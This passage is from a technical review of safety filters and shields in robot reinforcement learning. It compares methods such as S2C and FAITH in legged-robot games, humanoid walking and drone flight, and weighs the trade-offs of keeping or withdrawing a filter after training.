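*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to two-player games. With perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game if both players use only safe policies, so neither player can do better by switching to another safe policy.

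The method, S2C, first trains a filter against a simulated opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the task policy with the filter in place and keeps the filter at deployment. The policy gets no penalty for the filter's corrections, but it experiences their effects, and the researchers say it learns to "cooperate with the filter".

The researchers tested S2C in a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a field of 5.2 by 3 metres. Each robot tries to reach the opponent's line first, and loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Four other methods trained without the S2C filter, and the researchers then tested each with and without it. The table gives results against the other methods, averaged over five training runs.

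| Training method | Wins, no filter in test | Wins, filter in test | Games without a violation, no filter | Games without a violation, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | not tested | 76.5% | not tested | 90.0% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Penalty for violations | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

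Adding the filter afterwards made all four methods safer but barely changed how often they won. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, it lowered the first method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. The researchers explain that these policies kept proposing actions that the filter had to correct.

They also tested the second version on a real robot against a person, with ten trials in each role. S2C scored in seven trials as attacker and defended successfully in seven as defender, while the next best method succeeded in five and six. Ten trials per role are too few to show reliably which method is better.

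These results favour keeping the filter throughout, but the filter was imperfect. In simulation, S2C still broke a safety rule in one game out of ten. Because the researchers did not test S2C without its filter, the results don't show how much of its safety comes from the policy.

### FAITH and the missing guarantee

*FAITH* trains a filter without a model of how the robot moves. One network predicts the worst harm that would follow from an action, even if the robot then did its best to avoid harm. A second network, the filter, corrects the proposed action. Its training objective penalises the size of the correction and, with a large weight λ, any predicted harm above the accepted level.

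This filter still works when no safe action exists, a case the separation theorem excludes. Its output then approaches the action with the lowest predicted harm. In one test, a simulated humanoid was pushed hard near a protected area representing a person, and it gave up its balance to fall away from the area.

When the humanoid only had to walk near protected areas, all but two of 4,096 episodes (99.95%) were safe. An ordinary walking policy without a filter was safe in 80.4% of episodes, and FAITH kept 97% of that policy's return.

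In a separate driving task, when the policy didn't train through the filter, the average return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe episodes fell from 100% to 98.4%.

The researchers apply the separation theorem to their method, but warn that the result is "not a guarantee for the deployed controller" because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one. An experiment with a point moving along a line shows that the filter can be sensitive to the maximum value of λ. At the normal maximum, every episode that could be safe was safe. At half that maximum, 99.99% of these episodes were safe, and at a quarter, 0.01% were.

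### When the filter is the problem

Some supervisors can't be kept, because they need laboratory equipment or too much computing power. A filter that can be kept may still be inaccurate. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) tested filters on a policy that had to transport deformable material to a target area. The policy alone was safe in 57.8% of attempts. With a filter trained in advance and left unchanged, only 18.2% were safe. With a filter that kept adapting to the current policy and environment, 80.2% were safe. The separation theorem doesn't cover the adapting filter, because it assumes the filter never changes.

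Even an accurate filter can make some safe episodes unsafe. The filter in *Detecting Is Not Choosing* used an exact simulator and made robot policies safer in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. In one set of 500 paired episodes, it made 122 unsafe episodes safe, but it also made 7 safe episodes unsafe.

A filter with a formal guarantee can lose it in practice. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues softened their filter's limits so that it could always find a solution. Their real drone's prediction errors included many outliers, so they designed the filter for errors less than half as large as the biggest one they had measured. During training in a simulator of that drone, between 2.7% and 11.9% of steps broke a limit despite the filter.

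Excess caution can lower performance too. On the walking task, a simpler filter that ignored most of the humanoid's dynamics matched FAITH's 99.95% safety rate at its two most cautious settings, but earned 8% and 11% less reward.

A filter can also stop working during use, for example if a sensor fails or a calculation takes too long. The robot then acts on its policy alone. Suppose this happens in one of every 1,000 episodes and the filter otherwise prevents every accident. A policy like the one Gadipudi and colleagues trained with soft actor-critic, which collided in 98% of episodes without its filter, would have about 98 accidents in 100,000 episodes. A policy that has an accident in 1% of episodes without its filter would have about one.

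There can also be some mathematical support for the safety of a policy without a filter. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that a robot never collides if it always breaks the filter's condition by less than α times the safety margin, where α is the constant in that condition. With α = 2 per second and a margin of 10 centimetres, the robot may approach an obstacle up to 0.2 metres per second faster than the filter would allow. Small errors don't add up over time, because the permitted approach speed falls as the robot gets closer.

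This result holds for robots that control their velocity directly. For robots that control acceleration, such as drones, the time between control steps can use up most of the margin, so the researchers measured safety in test flights. In 17 of 18 flights without a filter, every drone reached its goal without contact. The flights still needed laboratory motion capture to locate the drones.

### Withdrawing in training, then keeping a supervisor

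A designer can train the policy to be safe alone and still deploy it with a supervisor. The supervisor then catches some of the policy's remaining mistakes, and the policy can cope if the supervisor fails. None of the gradual-withdrawal studies described earlier reports its final policy's performance both with and without the supervisor, so there is no direct test of this combination.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents, some with a monitor that replaced unsafe actions and was not gradually withdrawn. They tested the agents with and without the monitor and concluded that training with such a monitor always risks creating dependence on it.

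The drone experiments of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues come closest to measuring the combination. They kept the filter fully on during training but subtracted a penalty for each correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2$$

In this formula, α is the weight of the penalty, and larger corrections reduce the reward more. The simulated drone had to fly a figure of eight that extended slightly outside the permitted area, so following it exactly would have broken the rule. The best possible return was 250.

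| Training condition | Return, filter in test | Return, no filter in test |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the filter on, the drone policy trained with the stronger penalty (α = 10) earned only 3.4 points less than the best policy, well within the variation between tests. With the filter off, it still followed the path on average, while the α = 1 policy almost completely failed. The stronger penalty therefore protected the drone much better against a filter failure.

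Without the filter, every policy broke the drone's limits, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. No policy broke them with the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even after training with a penalty. The reward itself encouraged the drone to leave the permitted area, so gradually withdrawing the filter without a penalty would probably have taught it to do so.

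Training a policy to work without a filter can also lower its performance with one. Gadipudi and colleagues tested Yang and colleagues' filter-plus-reward method on teams of robots. With three robots and four obstacles, the teams reached almost no goals, even with the filter on. Every route passed close to something, and the added reward term penalised getting close. The method was designed for single robots, and the version tested was a rival team's.

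Putting the supervisor back can also cause conflict, because by the end of a withdrawal schedule the policy has adapted to acting alone and may propose actions that the supervisor blocks. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that adding a shield after training can harm performance more than training with one, because the agent may have learned an unsafe strategy that conflicts with the shield. In Snake, however, Könighofer and colleagues found that a policy trained without a shield won about as often, once shielded, as policies trained with one.

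If withdrawal has worked, the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions, and an accurate supervisor has little to correct. An overcautious supervisor would still block safe actions that the policy learned to use after withdrawal. The designer could avoid this by deploying a supervisor that is more permissive than the one used in training and steps in only against severe dangers.
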